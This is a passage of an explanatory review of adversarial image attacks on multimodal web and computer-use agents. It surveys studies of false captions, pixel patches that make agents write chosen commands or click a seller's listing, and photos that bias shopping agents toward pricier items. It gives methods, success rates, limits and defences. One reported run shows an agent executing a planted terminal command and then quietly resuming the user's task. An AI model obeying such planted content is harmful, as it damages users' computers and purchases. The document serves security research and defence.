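The test also suggests that a marketplace can help by requiring sellers to state an item's colour, size or mileage in words. A dishonest seller can lie in those fields, but buyers and moderators can read the lie. The model gave text more weight than what it could see, so accurate listing text helped correct its errors, just as false captions misled it.

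### Following an attack through the agent

An agent with a captioner can fail at two points. The captioner may write something false, and the main model may believe it. Wu and colleagues wanted to measure these separately, so they drew the agent as a graph. Each component is a point, and an arrow from one to another means that the second uses the first's output. Every arrow gets a number between 0 and 1 for the harm that could follow from what passes along it:

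λ(e) = E[AdvIn(c)]

Here *e* is an arrow and *c* is the output it carries in one run. AdvIn(c), the adversarial influence of that output, is the highest attack success rate that could follow if the attacker corrupted nothing further along. In these experiments it is either 1 or 0, and a caption scores 1 if a model that obeyed it perfectly would reach the attacker's goal. E is the average over many runs, so λ is the share of runs in which the output scores 1.

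Wu and colleagues give a worked example. Suppose that the attacker corrupts 80% of the captions, and that the main model follows a corrupted caption half of the time. The arrow from the captioner to the main model gets 0.8. The arrow that carries the main model's actions gets

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

because 40% of the actions lead towards the attacker's goal. The caption arrow keeps its 0.8 even though this particular model ignores half of the bad captions, since a more trusting model in its place might follow all of them. A developer who replaces the main model can therefore keep the measurement of the captioner and repeat only the later one.

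For GPT-4o, the graph shows where each attack weakened. With the open captioner, λ fell from 0.92 to 0.31, so the agent reached the attacker's goal about a third as often as it received a corrupted caption. When GPT-4o wrote its own captions, λ fell by only half, from 0.38 to 0.19. In this second case, the encoder attack corrupted far fewer captions, but it was more likely to succeed when a caption was corrupted.

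One possible reason is that many of the open captioner's false captions contained instructions, which GPT-4o resisted, while the encoder attack mostly produced believable descriptions. Another is that GPT-4o was exposed to the encoder attack twice, once in its caption and again in the screenshot. The numbers on the arrows are consistent with either explanation.

The numbers on the arrows also depend on the attack used to measure them. A better attack would raise them, and Wu and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on the risk. A low number means only that these particular attacks rarely succeeded.

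### Adding a second check

A natural way to protect an agent from misleading photos is to have something check its work. Wu and colleagues tested two designs that developers had introduced to make agents more capable, both using GPT-4o with an open captioner.

In the *reflexion* design, a second language model, the *evaluator*, reviews the agent's whole attempt at the task. If the evaluator decides the agent hasn't done what the user asked, it writes a comment on what went wrong, and the agent tries once more. In the *tree search* design, the main model proposes up to three actions at each step, a *value function* scores how promising each one is, and the software takes the one with the highest score.

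The researchers then varied which components received the false caption and which received a clean one.

| Who received the false caption | With an evaluator | With tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Main model only | 25% | 26% |
| Main model and the added component | 36% | 38% |
| Added component only | 8% | 8% |

The rate was 31% without either addition. Compared with having no check, a check with clean information made the agent safer, and a check with the false caption made it less safe.

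The agent's first attempt served the attacker's goal in 31% of runs. When the evaluator read a clean caption, it approved these harmful attempts in 18% of all runs and sent the rest back. Second attempts served the attacker's goal in another 7%, for a total of 25%. When the evaluator read the same false caption as the agent, it approved harmful first attempts in 21% of runs. It also rejected some sound attempts, and in 6% of runs its comments steered the agent towards the attacker's goal. Second attempts added 15 points, for a total of 36%.

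Suppose the agent has picked the blue bicycle because its caption describes it as red. The evaluator checks the choice against the same caption, so its approval adds no new evidence about the bicycle. If the two components made unrelated mistakes, an evaluator that missed a third of harmful choices would cut a 31% rate to about 10%. A single altered photo that causes both mistakes removes most of that benefit.

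The evaluator can also undo a correct choice. If the agent correctly picks a red bicycle, an evaluator given the false caption may rate the attacker's listing as a better match and prompt the agent to try again. This gives the attacker a second chance that wouldn't exist without an evaluator, which is how the attack could succeed in 8% of runs even when the main model received only clean captions.

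Tree search creates a similar vulnerability. Wu and colleagues write that an agent becomes more exploitable as it explores more. An agent that considers only its most likely action may never consider buying the attacker's product. Tree search also proposes less likely actions, and an attack on the value function can give one of them the highest score.

The 36% and 38% figures probably better reflect what a developer would get by default. Wu and colleagues supplied clean captions to simulate an uncorrupted check, but an ordinary evaluator would rely on the same captioner as the agent. To match the clean result, a developer would have to give the evaluator information that the seller's photo can't alter. Even with clean captions, the evaluator approved 18 of every 31 harmful first attempts.

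These differences are fairly small. On 200 tasks, the rise from 31% to 36% is ten tasks, and a single rate of this size has a standard error of about three percentage points. Each comparison used the same tasks, which makes it more reliable than a comparison of two unrelated samples, and the evaluator and the value function moved the results in the same directions. The evidence is stronger for the direction of the effect than for its exact size.

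### What is known about newer models

No model in these experiments is newer than the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the rerun by Li and colleagues used models of the same generation. No published study appears to have rerun the full set of image tasks on a leading commercial model from 2025 or 2026. In 2026, Han and colleagues ran a version of the VWA-Adv attack against open models and measured success rates between 8.9% and 15.6%, counting only clicks that the browser carried out.

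*AgentVigil* (2025), which presents an automated method for finding prompt injections, partially reran the VWA-Adv study with text in place of photos. It split the tasks into two groups and tried the study's original handwritten text attacks on four models. On the group reserved for testing, the attacks succeeded against GPT-4o in 44% of cases, Gemini 2 Flash in 50% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 51%, so the newer models were no safer than GPT-4o here. The choice of tasks made a large difference. GPT-4o-mini followed the same attacks in 29% of cases in one group and 8% in the other, which is a reason for caution about small gaps between studies that used different parts of VWA-Adv.

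The encoder attack seems to work poorly on newer models. *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (2025) includes a test in which an agent chose among several products and the attacker altered one product's thumbnail. With the 2024 attack, GPT-4.1 chose the target 8.24% of the time, up from 7.06% with the original thumbnail, and Qwen-2.5-VL stayed at 4.71%. Those percentages would match seven, six and four choices out of 85, in which case the attack gained only one extra choice. The attack did slightly better in a separate experiment with eight products per page, where random choice would give 12.5%. GPT-4.1 picked the target in 19% of rounds, but Qwen-2.5-VL picked it in only 11%.

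Success rates are also low when models are only asked to describe an image. *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) adapted the 2024 encoder attack and asked commercial models to caption the altered pictures. By the looser of two criteria, the attack succeeded 10% of the time on both GPT-4o and GPT-5, 7% on Gemini 2.5 and never on Claude 4.5. GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o, so newer models aren't necessarily more resistant. A false caption is also only the first step towards a harmful action, as the graph shows.

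Current models may still misperceive altered photos, even if an attack from 2024 has low success rates. *V-Attack* (2025) introduced a newer way of altering what a model perceives in a picture, and the method was highly effective in its tests against leading commercial models of the time. *ANGLER* (2026) tested much more recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, in the VisualWebArena agent software. But it used newly generated attacks, so its results can't show how those models would handle the original altered photos.

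The captioner attack did not need to fool the main model's vision. GPT-4V interpreted most of the altered images correctly but still followed the captions. A better main model therefore helps only if it gives more weight to its own reading of an image than to the caption, or if the developer removes the open captioner.

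## Altered images that trigger a chosen action

When an altered photo gives an agent a false description, the agent still chooses its own action. An attacker with a copy of the agent's main model can instead compute an image that makes the model write a particular command, such as a click on the attacker's listing or a visit to an outside website.

### How pixels can select a command

A language model writes its answer one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole command is therefore a product:

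P(command) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Here t₁ to tₙ are the tokens of the command. Each factor also depends on the user's request, the agent's earlier actions and the screenshot. The attacker can change only their own picture within the screenshot, but they can use the model's parameters to calculate which small pixel changes raise the product. The calculation is the same as for a false caption, except that the target text is a command.

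Long commands are harder to produce exactly. A setting called *temperature* controls how randomly the software picks tokens. At a temperature of one, it follows the model's own probabilities, so if each token in a command has a probability of 99%, a 10-token command comes out intact 90% of the time and a 52-token command only 59% of the time. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so both commands come out intact every time.

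An image that works in this calculation can still fail on a real site because the attacker controls only one patch of the screen, the page around that patch changes between visits, and the agent's software ignores answers in the wrong format.

### A desktop wallpaper and a Bluesky post

In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) tested how a single altered image, which they called a *malicious image patch*, could affect an agent that operates a Windows computer. The agent ran on open models from Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision family. It answered each screenshot with a short program, which its software then executed.

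The researchers put the patch in the middle of a desktop wallpaper and in the picture in a post on the social network Bluesky. Each time it filled about a seventh of the screen, while the altered photos in VWA-Adv filled less than 5% of the page. They designed one patch to make the agent run a program that overloaded the computer's memory, and another to make it open a pornographic website. An attempt counted as a success only if the model's output exactly matched the attacker's program, which was 33 tokens long for the first goal and 52 for the second.

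Patches made for one screen and one request always worked on that combination. With new requests on the same screen, they succeeded in 57% to 100% of cases at temperature zero. They never worked on new screens, even when only the desktop icons had moved.

The researchers then computed patches for many screens and requests at once. These patches succeeded on held-out screens and requests every time at temperature zero and 75% to 90% of the time at temperature one. But the new screens still resembled the old ones. Icons never covered the patch on the wallpaper, and the malicious post always came first in the Bluesky feed, whereas a seller can't be sure that an image will always appear in the same position.

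Changes to the agent's software made the patches less reliable. When the researchers replaced the program that finds buttons and text on the screen, success at temperature zero ranged from 40% to 98%. They also asked the agent to open Bluesky and summarise the latest posts, and the agent took up to ten steps to reach the patch. On new versions of the feed, the patch worked in 67% of cases for the memory program and 42% for the website, again at temperature zero.

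Aichberger and colleagues also built a single wallpaper patch for three Llama models, and it worked on them in at least nine of ten attempts. It failed on a fourth Llama model they had not used to build the patch, although it made that model slightly more likely to produce the attacker's program.

Aichberger and colleagues argue that even a success rate of one in a million could compromise hundreds of computers if agents become as popular as chatbots. That assumes hundreds of millions of agents see the patch. A wallpaper or a widely shared post might conceivably reach a large audience, but a photo of one used bicycle reaches only the agents that search for used bicycles nearby. They also suggest that a patch could make agents share the post that carries it, so that it spreads without further help from the attacker, but they left that for future work.

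### Pages that keep changing

Two searches for the same product can return different listings in a different order. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*, tested how this variation affects attacks that use an altered image. They made templates of six shopping, social media and music sites, including Amazon and the Chinese video site Bilibili, and filled them with varying content from the real sites, so the attacker's image could appear in different places and next to different content. For each site, they tested the attack on 1,200 screenshots with pictures and requests that they hadn't used to build it.

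The attacker's goal was to make the agent open a particular web address. Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model wrote the exact command. They compared their attack, Chameleon, with a rerun of the Oxford method, for which they made twelve screens per image by hand.

| Model behind the agent | Oxford method | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 11.1% | 50.1% |
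| OS-Atlas-Base-7B | 6.8% | 32.6% |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 5.8% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 8.6% | 16.6% |

The Oxford patches worked on most new screens in the original study. Much of the drop in success in the rerun probably comes from the moving image and the greater variety of pages, but the rerun also used different models and a different target command.

Chameleon differs from the Oxford method in two ways. Zhang and colleagues computed each image over a large number of automatically generated pages, and they chose pixel changes that drew the model's *attention*, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next token. The variety of pages mattered more. Replacing the generated pages with 100 hand-collected screenshots lowered the success rate from 32.6% to 16.7% on OS-Atlas and from 50.1% to 34.0% on LLaVA. Removing the attention component lowered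 it only to 28.0% on OS-Atlas and 42.6% on LLaVA.

The success rates behind these averages varied widely between sites. Against UI-TARS, Chameleon succeeded 8% of the time on QQ Music and 42% on Bilibili. Zhang and colleagues consider their rates a lower bound, because they counted an extra space or "www" in the address as a failure even if the agent would have opened the same site. But they also used a perturbation budget of 32, twice that of Wu and colleagues, which makes the attack easier and the changes harder to hide.

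Most of these tests ended once the model answered. Zhang and colleagues also ran one demonstration in which the agent controlled a browser on an isolated copy of the music site NetEase Cloud Music. The agent opened the first recommended playlist, as the user had asked, when the page showed the original picture, but went straight to the attacker's promotional page when it showed the altered one.

### Getting the browser to click

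Making an agent click a particular listing is harder than making it open a web address. The command to open an address is the same on every page, but the listing's number changes with the page, so an image that always produces "click 21" will often select somebody else's listing.

Han and colleagues designed WebMirage to work even when the number of the attacker's listing changes. They computed each image over many rearranged versions of a page and updated the target to match the listing's number in each version. To succeed on all of them, an image has to make the model select the attacker's listing whatever its number, so encoding one fixed number isn't enough.

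The researchers also analysed the agent's code to find which part of the model's answer the software keeps. They targeted only that part, which shortened the average target from 88 tokens to 9.5, and the average success rate rose from 70.4% to 91.9%.

Han and colleagues tested the attack on 2,250 tasks. 1,710 of them used 13 real websites, including Amazon, Airbnb and the care-services site Care.com, and the rest used the VisualWebArena shop. The researchers uploaded nothing to the real sites. They replaced one picture on each page with the altered version in their own browser, so no other visitor could see it. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked on the attacker's item in the browser. Without an attack, the agent had completed every one of these tasks and chosen a different item.

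WebMirage averaged 91.9% across four agent set-ups, while the strongest earlier method, Chameleon, averaged 17.4%. The gap depends partly on the goal. Chameleon was built to produce a web address, which never changes. Han and colleagues adapted it to produce a click on a fixed number, which they expected to fail when the numbering changed. The comparison shows that Chameleon is poorly suited to clicks, but it is weak evidence of how WebMirage would do at Chameleon's original task.

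The 91.9% also comes from the same page arrangements used to compute the images. On new arrangements of shopping, accommodation and tutoring sites, success fell by less than five percentage points. On Care.com, where the pictures were often smaller, it fell by five to eight points, to between 61% and 75%. In a stricter test on shopping pages, with new neighbouring items and repeated changes of position, success averaged 80.0%.

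The size of the image had a larger effect. Han and colleagues built and tested images separately for each size. Success fell from 97.4% when the image filled 10% of the screenshot to 85.3% at 5% and 62.8% at 2%. The 2% result is the most relevant to a marketplace that shows dozens of small thumbnails. Reducing the perturbation budget from 16 to 8 also lowered success on shopping tasks, from 93.8% to 73.2%.

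Once an agent had clicked on the wrong item, it usually carried on with the task. The SeeAct agent selected the attacker's item in 90.0% of runs, and in 86.9% it went on to complete the purchase, booking or choice of provider. Most of the remaining runs stopped because of pop-ups, login pages or loading errors, so the agent seldom corrected its mistake.

When an image was visible but irrelevant to the user's request, the agents selected it in only 1.8% to 3.0% of cases. An attack that mostly affects users looking for a bicycle would be harder to notice, because a user searching for a lamp might become suspicious if the agent clicked on a bicycle.

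These attacks require full access to the agent's code and model while the attacker prepares the image. The six models are also fairly small and open, and were released between 2023 and early 2025. Han and colleagues left out agents that click on screen coordinates instead of labelled elements.

### From the model's answer to a changed computer

In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) went beyond clicks and measured how often an altered image on a web page could make an agent run a harmful command on its computer, such as one that copies a private key, deletes a folder or stops a service. They ran the agents in isolated virtual machines and hosted the images on pages they controlled. The 600 trials covered every combination of 15 attacker goals, two kinds of page, four harmless user tasks and five models.

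They measured success at three points:

- **Model output:** the model's answer contained the attacker's complete target text. This happened in 84.5% of cases.
- **Accepted action:** the agent's software recognised the answer as the attacker's action. This happened in 47.0%.
- **End-to-end success:** a check of the computer afterwards found the intended change, such as a copied file or a stopped service. This happened in 20.3%.

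The first measure gave a rate four times higher than checking the computer did. The differences between models were even larger.

| Model | Model output | Accepted action | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |

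UI-TARS produced the attacker's text every time, but the attack never changed the computer. In the live runs, UI-TARS clicked in the wrong places or repeated itself, while EvoCUA often kept inspecting the page without acting. The agents' weaknesses protected the computer, not any recognition of the attack. An agent that operates a computer more reliably might also carry out a planted command more reliably.

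The software's strictness doesn't explain the whole drop from 84.5% to 47.0%. Liu and colleagues measured the model's output on stored images but tested the later stages in a live browser, where rendering, cropping and compression can alter the picture. Some attacks may therefore have failed before the model wrote anything.

In one successful run, the agent opened a terminal, ran the planted command, and then returned to the software installation the user had asked for. A user who checked only whether the installation worked would have found nothing wrong.

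The set-up favoured the attacker in several ways. Liu and colleagues built a separate image for each model. Each image was 700 by 500 pixels, which would fill about 17% of a 1920-by-1080 screen, and the perturbation budget was about 32. All four harmless tasks already required the agent to open a terminal, so the attacker's command differed less from the user's task than it would have from a shopping task. The image also had to stay in its planned position. It produced the target text in 11 of 12 trials there and in none of 96 trials at eight other positions. The owner of a fixed project page could therefore use such an image, but a seller whose listing moves with every search couldn't.

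### Redrawn images and control of the whole page

The attacks described so far start from an existing picture and limit how much each pixel can change. Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026), in a separate study also titled *MIRAGE*, first used an image generator to change the content of an advertisement or a seller's image while trying to keep it natural-looking. Their attack, MIRAGE-Web for short, then adds small pixel changes in the darkest parts, where people are less likely to notice them.

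The researchers tested the attack on stored screenshots for 163 tasks from 137 websites. The attacker controlled a region of about 300 by 300 pixels, or roughly a tenth of the screenshot. SeeAct, the agent in most of these tests, works in two stages, and the researchers measured attack success at each. In the first stage, the model describes its next action in words. The attack succeeded if a sentence in that description was close enough in meaning to the attacker's target, or named both the target action and the target element. In the second stage, the model picks a page element, and the attack succeeded only if the model chose the exact target action on the exact target element.

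Across four open models, MIRAGE-Web succeeded in 95.0% to 98.3% of cases at the first stage and 70.2% to 97.2% at the second. With Llama 3.2, about a quarter of the attacks that changed the description didn't lead to the intended element. The tests didn't carry out actions on a live site, so these rates are closer to the first two measures in AgentHijack than to its end-to-end rate. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the attack weakens when the agent uses a different screen resolution.

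Thirty people compared pairs of screenshots, one with MIRAGE-Web and one with an older attack, and picked the one that looked malicious. They picked MIRAGE-Web in 22 of 300 comparisons. This shows that MIRAGE-Web's image is less conspicuous than pop-ups, visible instructions or noise across a whole page, but not that people would overlook it on its own. The researchers found that it could be quite noticeable on a plain, light background.

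In *WebInject*, Wang, Bloch and colleagues (2025) studied a much stronger attacker, who controls the page's source code and can change pixels anywhere on the page. They also accounted for the colour profile of the user's monitor, which can slightly alter the pixel values in a screenshot. In the first version of the paper, titled *EnvInjection*, the attack produced the exact target action in 96.3% to 97.5% of cases on five open models. The usual target was a click at a randomly chosen point on the screen.

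The researchers computed each perturbation for a particular page, request and action. When they ignored the colour profile and applied changes computed on a screenshot directly to the page, the attack never worked, which shows how fragile attacks that rely on exact pixel values can be. However, Han and colleagues obtained high success rates with photos that a real browser displayed, so a seller's photo may not always fail for the same reason.

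### Why the success rates can't be ranked

The headline rates refer to different events.

| Study | What the attacker can change | What counts as success | Headline rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aichberger and colleagues | One patch, a seventh of the screen | The model writes an exact program | 75–100% on new screens |
| Zhang and colleagues | One picture that moves around the page | The model writes an exact command to open an address | 16.6–50.1%, by model |
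| Han and colleagues | One picture that moves around the page | The browser clicks on the attacker's item | 91.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | One picture in a fixed place | A check finds the intended change on the computer | 20.3% |
| Dai and colleagues | One region, about a tenth of the screenshot | The model picks the exact action and element | 70.2–97.2%, by model |
| Wang and colleagues | The whole page | The model writes an exact action | 96.3–97.5%, by model |

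A click on a listing is a short, ordinary command, and the agent was about to click on some listing anyway. Running a command that copies a private key departs much further from the user's task. The 20.3% in AgentHijack could therefore represent a more serious danger than the 91.9% in WebMirage, although AgentHijack's images worked only in a fixed place.

Han and colleagues' rate applies only to tasks the agent can do, because they removed those it failed without an attack, as Wu and colleagues had done for VWA-Adv. Perturbation budgets also differed, from 16 in WebMirage to about 32 in Chameleon and AgentHijack.

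The same method can score very differently when another group tests it. The Oxford patches succeeded 75% to 100% of the time on new screens in the original study, but 6% to 11% in the rerun by Zhang and colleagues. WebInject reached about 97% in the original tests. When Dai and colleagues rebuilt it without the original code, it succeeded in 26% to 82% of cases, even though they let it alter the whole page and accepted answers that weren't exact matches. A group that presents a new attack has more reason to tune its own method than the ones it compares against, and a rerun may leave out parts of the original or pursue a different goal. Comparisons within one study are still more informative than comparisons between headline rates from different studies, particularly when they vary a single condition such as image size.

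### Transfer between models

A seller doesn't know which model a buyer's agent uses, so an image that works on only one model affects only some buyers. Han and colleagues found that whether an image works on other models depends on how closely the models are related. An image built on one model succeeded in 81.2% to 93.5% of cases on newer versions or close relatives of that model, and in 4.5% to 23.8% of cases on models from other families. The image made the attacker's command more likely on every model they tested, but in other families the increase was usually too small to change the click.

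Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern at lower rates. OS-Atlas and UI-TARS both derive from Qwen2-VL, and images built on one of these three models sometimes worked on another. On one site, for example, an image built on OS-Atlas succeeded 19.2% of the time on Qwen2-VL. No image transferred between these three models and LLaVA in either direction.

The Oxford patch failed even on the fourth Llama model, which was an earlier training stage of one that the researchers had included. One possible explanation is the length of the target. The patch had to produce a 33-token program without error, while WebMirage needed only the few tokens that specify a click. If an image raises the probability of each token somewhat less on a related model, that model may still output a short command correctly but not a long program. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

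To attack a closed commercial model, the attacker has to build the image on another model and rely on the attack transferring. Dai and colleagues' images, built on LLaVA, succeeded in 8.4% of cases against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 13.2% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They didn't report how often the models would have chosen the target action without an attack, but other attacks in the same test scored as low as 1.6%, so chance probably doesn't explain all of the successes. Written instructions in the same region did about as well, with the better of two versions succeeding 13.5% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 12.3% on Gemini. Against these two models, computing an altered image had little advantage over plain text, except that people were less likely to notice the alteration.

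### Do newer open models resist better?

Newer open models seem to resist images that an attacker built without access to them. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) tests recent models from the Qwen, Kimi, GLM and EvoCUA families as agents choosing a product. A perturbation computed with CLIP, the public image and text encoder, did no better than the unaltered picture. Neither did product images from another attack, which used an image generator, and these often looked unnatural. The tests only cover steering an agent toward a product, and an attack that triggers an exact command would probably be harder to transfer.

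Models show much less sign of resistance when the attacker has the model itself. Qwen3.5-4B, a 2026 model, had the highest end-to-end attack success rate in AgentHijack, at 55.8%, more than twice that of the older Aguvis-7B. The larger Qwen3.5-9B resisted better than the 4B model at every stage, but it still produced the attacker's text in 70.8% of cases. Because each model was attacked with its own image and the agent software also varied, these results can't separate the effect of a model's age from the effects of its size and training.

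Han and colleagues came closer to a like-for-like comparison by testing WebMirage on two successive versions of LLaVA in the same SeeAct agent. It succeeded in 88.4% of cases on version 1.5 and 86.4% on version 1.6. Both versions are now old, and version 1.6 was also much larger, with 34 billion parameters compared with 13 billion.

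## Listing photos that bias what a shopping agent buys

A user who asks for "a good used bicycle" leaves the agent to choose among many acceptable listings. In *preference manipulation*, a seller alters a photo so that the agent prefers their listing. The agent still compares the listings, picks one and reports back, as the user asked, and its log looks normal. The photo contains no instruction, unlike the lettering used in 2024 to instruct phone agents which product to choose, so a filter that looks for instructions may miss it. The seller only needs to improve the listing's odds of being chosen, whereas WebMirage forces an exact click.

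In a hypothetical market, five sellers offer equally good bicycles at the same price, and shopping agents make 1,000 purchases. Each listing has a 20% chance of being chosen, so each seller makes about 200 sales. If one seller alters a photo and raises that listing's chance to 50%, that seller makes about 500 sales, and the other four drop to 12.5% each, or about 125 sales.

The seller now makes 500 sales, and each rival makes 125 instead of 200, although the rivals' listings are as good as before. Buyers lose nothing as long as the bicycles are equal. But if the seller adds $20 to the price and agents still choose that listing half the time, buyers overpay by $10,000 in total. A single buyer would struggle to notice, because 200 of the 500 customers would probably have bought from this seller anyway, and one purchase isn't enough to tell whether the altered photo changed the agent's choice.

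### Changing the photo and the description together

*Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (October 2025) found that an older photo attack barely changed GPT-4.1's choices, and introduced a stronger attack that changes both a listing's photo and its text. In tests of the new attack, an agent saw a page of eight films or eight products and received a general request that several of them would satisfy, such as one for a Bluetooth speaker. The researchers picked the attacker's item at random, so the chance of the agent choosing it without an attack was again 12.5%.

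The attacker could edit only their own item and had no access to the agent's model, but could see the user's request and the agent's answers. A language model used those answers as feedback to reword the item's description over several rounds, and was not allowed to include false information. The attacker also made small pixel changes to the photo, computed on public CLIP models, to move it towards the general idea of a desirable product. A real seller wouldn't see a stranger's request, but could learn something similar by running the same agent on their own searches.

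The table shows how often each model chose the attacker's item, over 100 rounds per figure.

| Model | Products, text changed | Products, text and photo changed | Films, text changed | Films, text and photo changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 67% | 71% | 59% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 61% | 62% | 53% | 56% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-32B | 33% | 41% | 26% | 32% |
| Pixtral-Large | 17% | 21% | 38% | 40% |

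The description accounted for most of the effect. Adding the photo raised the rate by zero to eight percentage points, 3.5 on average. Each figure comes from only 100 rounds, so most of these gaps, taken individually, could be due to chance, though the photo never lowered the rate. On GPT-4.1 in the shop, the combination reached 71%, against 70% for a cruder attack that filled the description with superlatives, although the paper calls the combination "significantly more powerful" than earlier methods.

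The combined attack was much harder to spot than the superlatives alone. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 to find the one manipulated item among the eight. It succeeded 97% to 98% of the time with the superlatives, 26% with the combined attack and 20% when only the photo had changed. Random guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time.

In a separate experiment, the researchers left the text unchanged and altered only the thumbnail. They chose features that many shoppers search for, such as a material or a brand, and altered the image so that a model would associate it with that feature. The rate at which GPT-4.1 selected the product rose from 11.8% to 18.8%, and Qwen's rate rose from 6.5% to 25.3%. If a table isn't marble but the altered photo makes the model identify it as marble, the model is wrong about the product, not just more likely to choose it. A photo may therefore influence an agent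 most when it changes an apparent fact that the user asked about.

### Choosing the expensive product

An agent's choice is hard to call wrong when several items would satisfy the user. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, Qian and Kang (2026) used a task with a clear right answer, which was to buy the cheapest item. They built 200 test screens in the style of Amazon, eBay and Taobao, each with one item priced between $10 and $50 and another between $200 and $2,000. Their attack, PriceBlind, altered only the expensive item's photo and left both prices on the screen as text.

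Without an attack, the phone agents Mobile-Agent-v2 and AppAgent each chose the expensive item 4% of the time. With the altered photo, Mobile-Agent-v2 chose it 82% of the time and AppAgent 79%. The attacker had the agents' models in these tests.

PriceBlind makes the model more likely to output a click at the expensive item's position, and it also moves the model's internal representation of the photo towards that of cheap everyday goods. A version designed only to induce the click succeeded 45% of the time against Mobile-Agent-v2, so a good part of the full attack's 82% success rate may come from a forced click rather than a changed judgement of value.

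Qian and Kang inspected the agents' written reasoning from successful attacks. In 45% of these cases, the agent acknowledged the high price but still presented the item as good value or as the basic model. In 30% it ignored the price, and in 25% it attached a neighbouring item's price to the expensive one. Qian and Kang caution that such explanations are rationalisations and don't prove how the attack works.

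The main limitation is that, to compute the photo, the attacker needs the test screenshot or equivalent knowledge of where the item will appear on the page. Qian and Kang acknowledge that this gives the attacker an advantage over a merchant who simply uploads a picture, and they don't present their rates as estimates for live shops.

In their tests on three commercial models from 2024, photos computed using open models led GPT-4o to choose the expensive item 41% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro 39% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 35%, compared with 2% for each without an attack. The same caveat applies here, because each model received one screenshot and answered with one click position, with no later step in which to check the price.

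Only a side test included a firm price limit. In that test, the attack succeeded about 68% of the time when the user set a strict $50 limit, 91% when they asked for something budget-friendly, and 95% when they wanted the best deal in a hurry. Qian and Kang don't consider these figures comparable with their main results, but the order is plausible because a vague request gives the agent more room to justify the attacker's item.

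In another preliminary test, the attack worked less often on agents that could read the page code. It succeeded 82% of the time against agents that saw only the screenshot, 52% against those that also read the code, and 13% against those that read only the code. Agents in the last group never received the picture, so the altered pixels can't explain the 13%, and Qian and Kang warn against treating it as a visual effect. Small differences in these side tests may also have causes other than the photo.

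PriceBlind's success rate fell from 82% to 12% when separate software checked critical facts, such as the price, before the agent acted. The check also lowered the agent's accuracy on unaltered screens from 96% to 88%. This defense works because software can compare two prices. The software has much less to check when the user asks for "a good used bicycle".

### How agents respond to ordinary marketing

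Agents also respond to the everyday practices of honest sellers and marketplaces. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) measured these effects in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, using a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows. They randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels, which let them separate the effect of each from the product's own appeal. The table shows how these changes would affect a product that an agent otherwise chooses 10% of the time.

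| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

A product's position on the page also affected the agents' choices. If all eight products were identical, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the one in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time, and about five times as often if that product were moved to the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 was more likely to choose products in the first column. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and the bias persisted when they received a plain text list.

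By this measure, the photo-only attack on GPT-4.1 had a modest effect. Its gain of seven percentage points was smaller than the gain from a tenth of a star, from a similar starting point, though the comparison is rough because the two experiments used different pages and products. The important difference is that the seller alone controls the photo, while the marketplace decides the position and awards the badge, and buyers supply the ratings.

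The seller also controls the description. Allouah and colleagues had a language model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agent, without inventing features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the agent. Three quarters of the rewrites had no detectable effect, but the best one added 23.6 points. Honest rewording can therefore sometimes influence an agent's choice more than an altered photo does.

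Selection rates have a ceiling, which can hide how strong an influence is. If an agent chooses both of two promoted products every time, the rate can't show which promotion has more force. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, got around this by raising the promoted product's price until the agent chose it only half the time over an otherwise identical rival:

PE = the smallest g for which S(g) ≤ ½

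Here g is the price increase, S(g) is the share of choices in which the agent picks the promoted product at that increase, and PE is the promotion's *price-equivalent*. For GPT-4o, one sentence describing a pair of headphones as a best-seller with over 10,000 customers was worth 12.9%, or about $17 on a $130 product. A recommendation from audio experts was worth 19.8%. A warning of low stock was worth only 1.6%, although the agent chose the low-stock product 95% of the time at equal prices. In the invented bicycle example, PE would measure how much the seller could add to the price before losing the advantage.

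These sentences were text, but a seller can put similar claims in a photo. In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) edited the picture of a 15-pack of Diet Pepsi to add misleading promotional cues, including false bestseller badges that a person could also read. An agent running on GPT-5 had to select the best of three pack sizes. It chose the 15-pack in 3 of 30 runs with the original picture and 23 of 30 with the altered one. When the page also showed a low rating for the 15-pack, the agent chose it in 7 of 30 runs. The experiment covers only one product and one agent, but the effect is large.

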